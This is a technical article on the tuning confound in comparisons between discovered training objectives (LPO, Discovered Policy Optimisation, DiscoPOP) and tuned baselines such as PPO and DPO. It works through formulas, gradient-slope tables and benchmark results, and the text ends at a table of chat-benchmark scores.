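# Unequal Tuning in Comparisons of Discovered and Hand-Designed Training Objectives

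## Discovered objectives, hyperparameters and the tuning confound

In machine learning, a training objective is the function that an algorithm minimises or maximises as it fits a model. Researchers have traditionally written these functions by hand. Automated search, using evolution, gradient-based meta-learning or a language model that proposes code, can now also produce a loss function, an update rule or a reward. Objectives found this way are called discovered, as opposed to hand-designed.

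Researchers usually present a discovered objective as a gain over a baseline, an existing method such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. But a training method's score also depends on its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Researchers may have used hundreds or thousands of trial runs to develop the discovered objective but run the baseline at default settings. The difference between the two scores then combines the effects of a better objective and better tuning. This problem is called the tuning confound, and the reported gain alone doesn't show how much came from each.

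### Two nested loops

Much of the work on discovered objectives concerns reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the function that turns a state into probabilities of actions. As Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

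return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a hyperparameter between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

Ordinary training is the inner loop. It starts from a randomly initialised network and repeatedly changes the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number computed from the network's outputs and the data. The outer loop changes how the loss is computed, to raise the score the network reaches after inner training.

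Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, give a version simple enough to write in two lines. Their loss M is a small neural network with parameters φ, and the model that it trains has parameters θ:

inner step: θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of M with respect to θ)

outer step: φ′ = φ − η · (gradient of the task loss at θ′ with respect to φ)

The task loss is a standard measure of performance, such as squared error. Because θ′ depends on φ, applying the chain rule through the inner step gives the gradient of the task loss with respect to φ. The outer step then moves φ in the direction that would have lowered the updated model's task loss.

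Other outer loops need no gradient through the training process. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues randomly perturbed φ, trained a fresh agent to the end under each perturbed loss, and moved φ towards the versions whose agents earned higher returns. In *RLDiscover* (2026), Li, Ge and colleagues had a language model rewrite parts of a reinforcement learning program. Their system trained an agent with each rewrite, dropped most candidates after a short run, and trained only a few finalists for the full length.

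The compute used by a search is counted in inner training runs, and a search needs many of them. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts one earlier method at 11,120 partial training sessions to find a loss for one small image classifier.

The result of each of those runs is also noisy. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it determines the network's initial weights and the random draws made during training. Li and colleagues trained a single evolved program three times on a simulated pick-and-place task, changing only the seed, and got returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

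### PPO's clipped objective

PPO relies on the advantage, A, which is the return expected after taking a particular action in a state minus the average return expected from that state under the current policy. An action with a positive advantage did better than usual and should become more likely. The simplest policy-gradient methods raise its probability in proportion to A, but several updates on the same batch of experience can change the policy far too much.

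Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the damage by tracking a ratio, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average, over the collected actions, of

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearer endpoint. The hyperparameter ε is the clipping range. Take ε = 0.2 and an action that had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat from there on, so the gradient vanishes. If its advantage is negative, the flat region starts below 0.08. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way: if a bad action has climbed to 0.15, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pulls it back down. (Software usually minimises, so PPO's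 loss is this quantity with the sign reversed.)

The value of a single scalar can change which objective wins a comparison. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. PPO averaged 0.76 with its clipping parameter ε at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. A rival objective, which replaced clipping with an adaptive penalty on the size of the policy change, scored between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on its own setting. An experimenter who ran PPO at 0.3 and the rival at its best setting would have wrongly ranked the rival first. PPO has many other settings, including the learning rate, the number of passes over each batch and the weight on an entropy bonus, an optional term that favours policies whose actions stay varied.

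### Splitting the observed gap

Call the amount by which a method, as run, falls below its own score at its best settings its tuning shortfall. Call the upward bias in a score that someone reported because it was the best of many noisy scores its selection effect. Any reported score then equals the method's score at its best settings, minus its tuning shortfall, plus its selection effect. Subtracting the baseline's score from the discovered method's gives

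observed gap = gap with both methods at their best settings
+ (baseline's tuning shortfall − discovered method's tuning shortfall)
+ (selection effect on the discovered score − selection effect on the baseline's score)

This is an identity and holds by definition. Here is an invented example with no selection effect on either side:

| | As run | At best settings | Tuning shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
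| Discovered loss | 95 | 96 | 1 |
| PPO | 80 (defaults) | 92 | 12 |
| Difference | 15 | 4 | −11 |

A paper that compared the two methods as run would report a gain of 15 points, but only 4 of them come from the objective. The other 11 arise because PPO was further below its tuned score than the discovered loss was, and anyone could have gained them by tuning PPO. The objective's share may be even smaller if the discovered loss was selected partly for a lucky score. Suppose the 95 was lucky, and fresh seeds put the discovered loss at 93 as found and 94 when tuned. Then luck accounts for 2 of the 15 points, tuning for 11, and the objective for 2.

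The last term of the identity arises because a search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, and a high score is partly luck. If the noise is normally distributed, the top scorer among 100 equally good candidates will look about two and a half standard deviations better than it is. Noise can also lead a search to the wrong candidate. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes this for agent scaffolds, the programs that organise a language model's calls. When evaluations had high variance, every automated search method picked scaffolds that did worse than a plain majority vote.

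Researchers can only estimate a method's score at its best settings by searching, and the estimate depends on the task, the length of training and the range of values they tried. Tuning a baseline means picking the best of many noisy scores, so selection also inflates a re-tuned baseline's score unless the final score comes from new seeds.

### Where the inequality comes from

The most visible asymmetry is in the search over the form of the loss. A discovery method tests thousands of different losses, while the baseline's form stays fixed. This is not unfair in itself, because the purpose is to find a better form, and any real improvement from the new form belongs in the first term of the identity. The search distorts the comparison through selection and through fit to the tasks used in the search, which is why held-out tasks matter.

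Unequal search over scalar settings, by contrast, directly affects the shortfall terms. The best current evidence on the size of this effect comes from offline policy learning, where agents learn from recorded data. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms across 114 datasets. On the 49 datasets where they could also run the algorithms' original code at published or closely matched settings, BCQ ranked above IQL, but the order reversed in their own tuned runs. The tuned runs also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal. Hyperparameters affected scores more than seeds did in 92% of algorithm–dataset pairs. Running more seeds on a badly tuned baseline therefore measures its score at those settings more precisely but doesn't correct for the poor tuning.

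Some discovery projects tune their baselines before the final comparison. The 2026 paper *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes a search whose fixed reference opponent, the tree-search method PUCT, used an untuned exploration constant of 2.0. The researchers tuned all 15 external baselines for the final tournaments, raising PUCT's constant to 5.0.

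The baseline may also run in a weaker implementation, which tuning may not fix. Poor code lowers the best score the baseline can reach, so its effect is counted in the first term of the identity and can't be distinguished there from a better objective. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five public implementations of PPO with matching hyperparameters on 56 Atari games. Three of them beat the human reference score in half of their trials, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. The same researchers repeated three published experiments on another algorithm, DDPG, with a different implementation, and two of the three conclusions changed. Results in discovery work are also sensitive to implementation. Li and colleagues report a median gain of 39.8% over their own version of the algorithm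 SAC on 17 tasks, but only 2.6% over stronger open-source versions on the nine of those tasks that had one.

Unequal tuning can also favor the baseline. If the discovered loss has to use settings that someone chose for the baseline, it may fall further short of its best performance than the baseline does, and the observed gap then understates its merit. Lu and colleagues used the settings that the developers of the Brax physics simulator had selected for PPO, and on a second set of games they tuned PPO and then gave its settings to the discovered losses. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) likewise lists one shared set of hyperparameters for PPO and for learned policy objectives, with PPO's clipping range at 0.2 throughout.

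The size of the handicap depends on the task and settings used in the search. A loss that evolved under PPO's settings has already adapted to them, so its shortfall on the search task may be close to zero. The shortfall may be larger on a new task with different settings, to which the loss has not adapted. Sharing settings also does not ensure that two methods are equally well tuned, since the same learning rate can leave one much further from its best performance than the other.

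### A hyperparameter change in disguise

A discovered loss can also contain a tuned hyperparameter. Multiplying a loss by 3 triples its gradient. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, this is equivalent to training on the original loss with a learning rate of 0.03. A search that can rescale its loss can therefore produce a new objective that differs from the old one only in its effective learning rate.

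Raymond and colleagues tested for this directly. They trained an image classifier at a range of learning rates, using either the standard cross-entropy loss or losses found by their search, with five runs per value. At low learning rates, the learned losses outperformed cross-entropy by what they call an "artificially large" margin, because the losses were compensating for the poor setting. The margin persisted near the best learning rate, so rescaling did not explain all of the improvement. They also note that earlier papers had reported accuracy gains of up to 5%, but that they could not obtain gains that large after heavily tuning the baselines' learning rate and number of training steps. They attribute part of the earlier gains to implicit tuning.

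A loss that changes during training can contain a hidden learning-rate schedule. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (2023) shows learned losses whose scale drifts during training, which amounts to varying the learning rate. Rescaling a loss by a constant does little under Adam, an optimiser common in reinforcement learning, because Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. But a learned loss in reinforcement learning can still mimic other hyperparameters. Lu and colleagues found that their learned loss kept the policy's actions more varied than PPO did, and PPO's entropy bonus has the same effect, with its strength set by a single coefficient. Only a sweep over that coefficient could show how much of the gain it would recover.

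A loss that works well without tuning is still useful because it saves its users the work of tuning, but this is a weaker claim than saying it is a better objective.

Hyperparameter tuning also does not explain everything that automated research finds. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes AI agents that improved machine-learning methods on 20 scientific benchmarks, where ten of the starting baselines were already tuned. When the agents could change only hyperparameters, and not the loss or the architecture, they recovered only a small fraction of their gains. The agents could normally change far more than the loss, so this result is stronger evidence for automated discovery in general than for discovered losses in particular.

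### Early history: MetaGenRL

Choosing a fair baseline has been a problem since modern work on learned losses for reinforcement learning began. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced MetaGenRL, which builds on DDPG. DDPG trains a critic network to predict return and adjusts the policy to raise the critic's prediction. MetaGenRL instead updates the policy with a learned loss, and the critic provides the gradient for updating that loss.

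The table gives mean returns after training new agents for a million environment steps. The MetaGenRL row reports returns for agents trained with a loss learned on Cheetah and Lunar, so Hopper is a held-out task.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Lunar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 2,552 | 2,363 | 258 |
| PPO | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |
| REINFORCE, in MetaGenRL's code | −88 | 1,804 | 168 |
| DDPG with later refinements | 8,315 | 2,718 | 288 |

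MetaGenRL beat PPO on all three tasks, and PPO came from a public library of tuned implementations, so it was not run with careless defaults. But PPO discards each batch of experience after a few passes, while MetaGenRL and DDPG keep and reuse theirs, which helps considerably when the number of steps is capped. The REINFORCE row is more informative because Kirsch and colleagues kept MetaGenRL's code and stored experience but replaced the learned loss with a classic hand-designed one. Scores fell on every task, so the learned loss was evidently contributing to MetaGenRL's performance.

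DDPG is the harder test for MetaGenRL because it shared MetaGenRL's refinements and, where they applied, its hyperparameters. DDPG scored higher than MetaGenRL on every task in the table, and three times as high on Cheetah. Lu and colleagues later wrote that MetaGenRL "fails to improve upon DDPG". This slightly overstates the result, since a version whose loss was learned on Hopper and Lunar reached 2,966 on Hopper, above DDPG's 2,718.

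## Discovered Policy Optimisation against PPO

MetaGenRL learned its whole policy loss and still fell short of the hand-designed algorithm it was built on. Three years later, Lu and colleagues kept PPO and replaced only the part of its objective that limits how far the policy moves, starting the search from PPO's own version of that part. The resulting loss beat PPO on most of the tasks they tried, although the search had used only one of them. They also re-tuned nothing for the new loss, which is a partial defence against the charge of unequal tuning.

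### PPO as a gain minus a penalty

Write r for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A for its advantage. PPO's clipped objective is algebraically the same as

r × A − max( 0, (r − clip(r)) × A )

The first term is the gain from making good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The second is a penalty that is zero while r stays inside the clipping interval and, outside it, grows just fast enough to cancel any further gain. With a clipping range of 0.2, an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, the gain is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 1.2, the same value as at a ratio of 1.2.

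Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, call a penalty of this kind a drift function. It must never be negative, and both its value and its gradient must be zero when the new policy equals the old one. They prove that an agent which maximises expected advantage minus any such drift, as PPO does, never gets worse from one update to the next and converges to an optimal policy.

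The theorem gives no reason to prefer one drift function to another, since it covers even a penalty that is zero everywhere and so limits nothing. It also assumes that the agent carries out each update exactly, whereas a real agent takes a few gradient steps on a sample of experience. Experiments are therefore needed to find which drift works best in practice, and the answer may depend on the learning rate, the number of passes over each batch and whatever else determines how far those steps move the policy.

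### Learning the penalty

Lu and colleagues used a small neural network to compute the penalty. Its eight inputs are simple functions of r and A, such as 1 − r, log r and their products with A. It has a single hidden layer of 128 units and 1,152 weights in total. The design forces the output to be a valid drift function. Every input is zero when r = 1 and the network has no constant terms, so the penalty is zero there. A last step subtracts one millionth and replaces negative results with zero, which keeps the penalty flat around that point. Before this step, they added PPO's penalty to the network's output so that the search began close to PPO. They named the trained result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO).

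The search ran for 672 generations with a population of 32, which makes 21,504 inner training runs. Each run lasted 30 million simulated steps, for a total of about 645 billion. Every run trained an agent on the same task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Brax simulates thousands of robots in parallel, so the search took two days on one machine with four GPUs. Performance was still rising when the search ended.

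The whole project used more compute than the search that produced LPO. Lu and colleagues also learned penalties on other Brax tasks, found that they looked much alike, and chose the one from Ant to present. In a separate experiment, they started the search from scratch instead of from PPO. This search used 350 pairs of training runs for each of roughly 400 updates, or about 280,000 runs, thirteen times as many as the search for LPO. The loss it produced performed much worse than LPO. The two searches also used different training tasks, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference, but LPO evidently owes a good deal of its performance to starting from a hand-designed objective.

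### The formula

A network with 1,152 weights is awkward to interpret or to copy into other code. Lu and colleagues plotted LPO's gradients, picked out two features that recurred across their searches, and wrote a formula that reproduces them. They call the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation. For actions with a positive or zero advantage, the penalty is

max( 0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh( (r − 1)A / 2 ) )

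and for actions with a negative advantage it is

max( 0, A log r − 0.6 tanh( A log r / 0.6 ) )

The function tanh nearly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. Each penalty is therefore negligible for small policy changes and grows smoothly for large ones. The constants 2 and 0.6 set where the growth begins, so they serve the same purpose as PPO's clipping range.

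The effect is easiest to see in the slope of the objective as r changes. A positive slope means that training pushes the action's probability up, and a negative slope means that it pushes the probability down. These values follow from the two formulas, with PPO's clipping range at 0.2:

| Advantage | Ratio r | Slope under PPO | Slope under Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
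| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| +1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

PPO stops promoting a good action once its probability has risen by a fifth, while Discovered Policy Optimisation still promotes it at 79% of full strength when the probability has doubled. For a bad action, Discovered Policy Optimisation lowers the probability well past PPO's limit, to about 0.56 times its value before the update, and then starts raising it again. Lu and colleagues call this reversal rollback. They say it is useful because the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor, which an agent trained with PPO might stop trying.

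These turning points depend on the size of the advantage, unlike PPO's clipping interval. At an advantage of −2, the turning point is at a ratio of about 0.70. The formula therefore only makes sense if advantages are on a standard scale, and Lu and colleagues normalise them within each batch.

### What PPO received

On Brax, the baseline was the simulator's own PPO code with the hyperparameters that came with it, which differ from task to task. Lu and colleagues changed only one thing, adding advantage normalisation because they saw that it improved PPO on most of the tasks. The discovered losses need normalisation, so withholding it from PPO would have credited those losses with the benefit of an existing technique.

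The shipped settings were probably good. Freeman, Frey and colleagues, in *Brax* (2021), describe exhaustive hyperparameter sweeps for PPO and say the settings they released typically solve a task in seconds to minutes. But a setting that solves a task quickly does not always give the highest return after a fixed number of steps, which is what LPO's search maximised. Lu and colleagues remark that Brax's PPO favours speed over data efficiency. Walker2D, one of the tasks on which they report beating PPO, was also not among the five tasks in Brax's first release.

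Normalisation rescales the advantages, which changes the balance between PPO's main objective and any entropy bonus. A bonus that was the right size before normalisation can be too big or too small afterwards. Lu and colleagues do not report repeating the sweep after they changed the code.

Lu and colleagues ran all three methods on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with settings they had tuned for PPO. This is the better of the two comparisons because PPO, the baseline, was tuned on the same games. They don't say how many trials the tuning took or which settings it covered.

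### The results

Lu and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds on each task. On Brax, LPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation both beat PPO on most tasks, and their results varied less between seeds. Discovered Policy Optimisation, the short formula, did as well as LPO, the network it imitates. Lu and colleagues published these results as learning curves with standard-error margins. In a later prize entry, they wrote that their methods significantly outperform PPO on the Atari-like games too, and suggested that Discovered Policy Optimisation or a successor could become the next standard algorithm.

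Lucky selection is unlikely to explain much of the gain over PPO. The search averaged over many candidates at each step instead of keeping the luckiest, and the final scores came mostly from held-out tasks. Selection could still have played a part when Lu and colleagues chose the Ant penalty over the others, but they say they chose it for readability and that the alternatives were similar. If the gain is misleading, the more likely cause is that PPO was tuned too little.

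### "No hyper parameter tuning"

The argument for reusing PPO's settings is sound but limited. Borrowed settings can handicap the new loss. The number of passes over each batch and the length of training also varied between tasks, while the search for LPO used only Ant's values. A loss that needed one particular set of values would have failed on some of these tasks.

But the argument covers only the settings that the two methods share. PPO's clipping range is a single number, while LPO uses 1,152 weights for the same purpose. The search chose these weights using 21,504 runs, all with a learning rate of 0.0003 and four passes over each batch. The statement that nobody re-tuned LPO afterwards is true only because the weights are counted as part of the method and not as settings. Lu and colleagues report no comparable search over PPO's clipping range, number of passes or entropy bonus.

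Discovered Policy Optimisation argues that because its search began near PPO, it directly tests whether PPO's drift function is optimal. If that function were optimal, the network could simply learn to add nothing. But the search tests PPO only at a single clipping range, with all its other settings fixed. The network can also approximate PPO with a different clipping range, and an improvement of that sort would really be a hyperparameter change.

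The table gives some reason to think that a wider clipping range could explain the gain. For advantages of ordinary size, the formula restrains the policy much later than PPO does at 0.2, roughly as a wider range would. However, PPO did worse at 0.3 than at 0.2 in Schulman and colleagues' tests, which makes it less likely that a wider range alone would recover the gain. Those tests used another simulator and other code, so the result may not hold on Brax. The gradual taper and the rollback could well matter. Sweeping PPO's clipping range on Ant would have helped considerably to separate these explanations, using a tiny fraction of the search's compute.

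A fully matched comparison would give PPO the same 21,504 runs on Ant, choose its settings there, and then freeze them for the other tasks. Five values each for the clipping range, the learning rate, the number of passes and the entropy bonus make 625 combinations, so the budget would allow 34 seeds of each. (Whether a search this large is worth the compute, given that later users can all benefit from it, is a separate question from whether the comparison was fair.) PPO would then have adapted to Ant as closely as its few settings allow, and the remaining gap on held-out tasks would be much better evidence about the form of the loss.

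Reuse may have hurt the discovered losses more than Lu and colleagues' results suggest because, as they warn, the search could have fitted LPO to details of the Brax code. If so, LPO's advantage could shrink in another implementation of PPO even with the same nominal settings, and users might have to tune it after all.

### The missing entropy control

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. On Ant, entropy fell during training under all three methods, but over ten seeds it stayed significantly higher under LPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation than under PPO. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the search discovered entropy maximisation by itself, using only the drift function, whereas human designers had added a separate bonus to get it.

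The rival explanation is that PPO only needed a larger entropy bonus, and the baseline may have had none. Lu and colleagues list no entropy coefficient among their training settings for the search. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, by Goldie and colleagues, sets the coefficient to zero in later Brax experiments with both PPO and LPO. If the 2022 baseline did the same, PPO was compared without its exploration term against a loss that supplies one.

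No published work appears to compare LPO with PPO at a tuned entropy bonus, though a small experiment in an appendix could easily escape notice.

We also cannot assume that PPO would catch up. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that adding an entropy bonus to PPO when training language models to reason moved the policy further from its starting point and consistently lowered accuracy. Language models start this training with useful behaviour that they can lose, while an Ant policy starts at random, so the result is weak evidence about Brax. Still, it shows that more entropy does not always improve performance.

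An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards randomness in every state, whatever the agent has experienced there, whereas rollback acts only on actions with a negative advantage, and only after the current round of updates has made them much less likely. If no bonus closed the gap in a well-run sweep, that would therefore be real support for the learned form. For now, the higher entropy is compatible with either explanation.

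### Learned drift functions under other search methods

Goldie and colleagues revisited LPO in 2025 to ask which search method finds the best drift function. They evolved a network as Lu and colleagues had done, once on Ant and once on four MinAtar games. They then trained other networks, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the evolved one, and automatically fitted symbolic formulas to it, which Lu and colleagues had done by hand. As an alternative, they gave the language model o3-mini the code and score of PPO's drift function and asked for better functions, returning the score of each proposal. They tested the best functions on ten environments with 16 seeds each. Besides the Brax and MinAtar tasks, these included the pole-balancing task Cartpole and the survival game Craftax-Classic.

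The imitations performed about as well as the evolved network and often transferred slightly better to new environments. Surprisingly, the language model's functions did significantly worse than the others on the environments used in the search but best on new ones.

Goldie and colleagues were ranking search methods, which makes their study hard to use for a comparison with PPO. They divided every score by that of the evolved network, and their discussion of LPO names no hand-designed baseline. PPO appears as the starting point for the language model. They tuned with some care, choosing the learning rate and the Adam optimiser's two averaging constants separately for each environment. Before the search, they used the hand-designed starting function to tune any settings that the language model's functions needed. But they kept PPO's clipping range and entropy coefficient fixed, so this study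 doesn't contain the missing control either.

Goldie and colleagues do provide an indirect comparison. In an excerpt from one exchange with the language model, PPO's drift function scored 0.970 and a proposed replacement scored 0.975. They don't name the task, but they list the replacement elsewhere as the winner on Ant. So the best function that the language model found there was about half a percent better than PPO, a difference that noise could easily produce. Since the evolved network clearly outscored the language model's functions on the search tasks, it probably outscored PPO on Ant as well, even with a tuned learning rate. On unfamiliar environments, however, functions descended from PPO by a few edits beat the evolved network, whereas Lu and colleagues had found the evolved loss ahead of PPO on such environments.

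Goldie and colleagues attribute the good transfer to these functions' similarity to PPO, but their printed code only partly supports this. The winner on Ant, like PPO, has no effect until the policy has moved some distance, but then behaves much more like Discovered Policy Optimisation. At an advantage of 1, it still pushes at half strength when a good action's probability has doubled, and at an advantage of −1, it starts to push a bad action's probability back up at a ratio of about 0.6. It has both of the features that Lu and colleagues singled out, which improved on PPO by half a percent in that one exchange.

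The winner on MinAtar places no penalty on actions with a negative advantage, so it has no rollback for them. It begins to pull good actions back once their probability has risen by about 19%, a stricter limit than Discovered Policy Optimisation's and close to PPO's. Two drift functions with nearly opposite shapes therefore transferred better than the evolved networks, so it is doubtful that a drift function needs LPO's particular shape to work on new tasks. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once and did not tune the evolutionary search, so a better-run evolution might still find a drift function that transfers as well as the ones o3-mini wrote.

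## DiscoPOP against Direct Preference Optimization

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write losses for training language models. They wanted to improve on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their chosen loss, DiscoPOP, scored higher than DPO on most chat benchmarks, but the margins were small enough that they could have been due to chance, and nobody had re-tuned DPO for the comparison.

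### DPO's loss

A model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good answers, before DPO starts. DPO then updates one copy of the model and keeps a second copy frozen as a reference. Write π for the probability that the updated copy gives to a whole answer, and π_ref for the probability that the reference gives to it. The loss depends on one number per pair, the log-ratio difference:

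ρ = log( π / π_ref ) for the preferred answer − log( π / π_ref ) for the rejected answer

The two copies start out identical, so ρ is zero for every pair at first. When ρ reaches 2, the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one by a factor of about 7.4. DPO minimises the average of

log( 1 + exp(−βρ) )

This formula comes from an older two-stage method. Developers first fit a reward model to the preferences, then trained the language model to maximise reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. If π is the best policy for that problem, the reward equals β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore skip the reward model. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the preferred answer is chosen with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βρ)), and DPO's loss is the negative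 logarithm of this probability.

The coefficient β controls how soon the loss stops pushing a pair apart. The slope of the loss with respect to βρ is −0.5 at the start and shrinks towards zero as ρ grows. The slope halves when ρ reaches about 22 at β = 0.05, but about 2.2 at β = 0.5. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

But β also scales the gradient, because the slope with respect to ρ itself is β times the slope above. Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that at a fixed learning rate, the model barely moves when β is very small, moves furthest at an intermediate value, and moves less again when β is large. Tuning DPO thoroughly therefore requires varying β and the learning rate together.

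### The search

Other functions of βρ give other algorithms. The hinge function max(0, 1 − βρ) gives a method called SLiC. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code and scores of four hand-designed losses, including DPO's, and prompted it for a new one. GPT-4 returned its reasoning, a name and Python code. If the code passed automatic checks, they trained a model with it and gave GPT-4 the score, and GPT-4 proposed the next loss. They tested about 100 losses this way.

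Every inner training run started from the same supervised fine-tuned (SFT) Gemma model with 7 billion parameters and used a set of about 7,000 preference pairs. The settings came from the public recipe for Zephyr 7B Gemma, a DPO model: a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, two passes over the data and β = 0.05. One run took about half an hour on eight GPUs, so the search needed roughly 50 hours of training. The score came from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale up to 10.

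DPO ran with the same settings. This was a reasonable baseline, since the recipe was written for DPO and the model it produced had the best MT-Bench score of any 7-billion-parameter model at its release. But Lu and colleagues report no sweep over DPO's β or learning rate on the chat task, while the discovered losses had to do well at β = 0.05 to be selected. The prompt included this value and let GPT-4 write extra hyperparameters into the code as constants, so GPT-4 could tune scalar settings as well as invent new forms.

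One of GPT-4's proposals happened to test a point in the missing sweep. It divided ρ by 2 before applying the logistic loss, which is the same as DPO at β = 0.025. It scored 7.869, slightly below DPO's 7.888 at β = 0.05. A proper sweep, like the one described in *Pre-DPO* (2025), would have taken 15 runs, or less than eight hours on the hardware used for the search. It first covers seven values of β, then four learning rates for each of the two best settings.

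### The DiscoPOP formula

DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss. Write σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The loss is

(1 − w) × log( 1 + exp(−βρ) ) + w × exp(−βρ), where w = σ( βρ / τ ) and τ = 0.05

The temperature τ determines how abruptly the blend changes. When β is also 0.05, the two cancel and w is σ(ρ), which is what GPT-4 wrote. Lu and colleagues added τ afterwards because, in the original code, changing β stretched the two component losses but not the weight that mixes them, so the loss changed shape. In the corrected formula, changing β stretches the whole curve along ρ. The two versions agree only at β = 0.05, the single value used in the search.

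The most surprising property of DiscoPOP is its slope at the start of training. At ρ = 0, the logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693, with slope −0.5, and the exponential loss is 1 with slope −1. The weight w is 0.5, and it rises at a rate of 0.25 / τ = 5 per unit of βρ. The slope of the blend is therefore

5 × (1 − 0.693) + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) ≈ +0.78

DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5. A positive slope means that training lowers ρ, so DiscoPOP's first update makes the preferred answers less likely relative to the rejected ones. The slope is positive because moving towards the preferred answer puts more weight on the exponential loss, which is larger than the logistic loss.

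The next table gives the slope at other values of ρ, from the same formula, with β = 0.05 throughout.

| ρ | Slope under DPO | Slope under DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.56 | −0.51 |
| −1 | −0.51 | +0.65 |
| 0 | −0.50 | +0.78 |
| 1 | −0.49 | +0.29 |
| 2 | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −0.44 | −0.75 |
| 10 | −0.38 | −0.61 |

The slope has the wrong sign only between a local minimum at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum at ρ = 1.44. When Lu and colleagues examined a model trained to write positive film reviews, 92.4% of the training pairs were above the maximum and only 1.35% were between the two points. A change of 1.44 is small for the log-probability of a whole answer, so ordinary changes to the model's weights probably move most pairs past the maximum.

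Once pairs are past it, the two losses differ in a way that no choice of β can remove. DPO always pushes harder on a pair the model has got wrong (negative ρ) than on one it has got right by the same margin, whereas DiscoPOP pushes harder on the right one, about 1.5 times as hard at ρ = 5 as at ρ = −5. This could help if many of the wrong-looking pairs are mislabelled. Lu and colleagues found some support for a related idea in the film-review data, where the preferred and rejected answers were much closer in quality for pairs caught between the minimum and the maximum than for the rest, so the labels of those pairs were probably less reliable.

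### PADLL is reweighted DPO

Another discovered loss, Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss (PADLL), treats pairs that the model currently gets wrong much as DiscoPOP does, but is far simpler. It multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9 when ρ is zero or positive, and by 0.45 when ρ is negative. The common factor of 0.9 has almost no effect under the Adam-type optimiser used here, so PADLL is effectively DPO with half weight on the wrong pairs. Its gradient is about 1.6 times as large at ρ = 5 as at ρ = −5, close to DiscoPOP's ratio.

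PADLL matched or beat DiscoPOP on most tests. So if DiscoPOP's advantage is real, it may have little to do with the exponential loss or the hump. Most of it might come from adding one hyperparameter to DPO, the weight on pairs with negative ρ, which a researcher could tune in a few runs.

### The scores

Lu and colleagues evaluated two DPO models on the chat benchmarks, their own and the official Zephyr 7B Gemma, which its developers had trained with the recipe. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, and the score is how often the model wins. The length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer answers. The summarisation test counts wins against the summaries that human raters preferred. All figures except MT-Bench are percentages.

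| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Summarisation | Summarisation, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, own run | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 | 82.82 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | – | – |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 | 81.88 |
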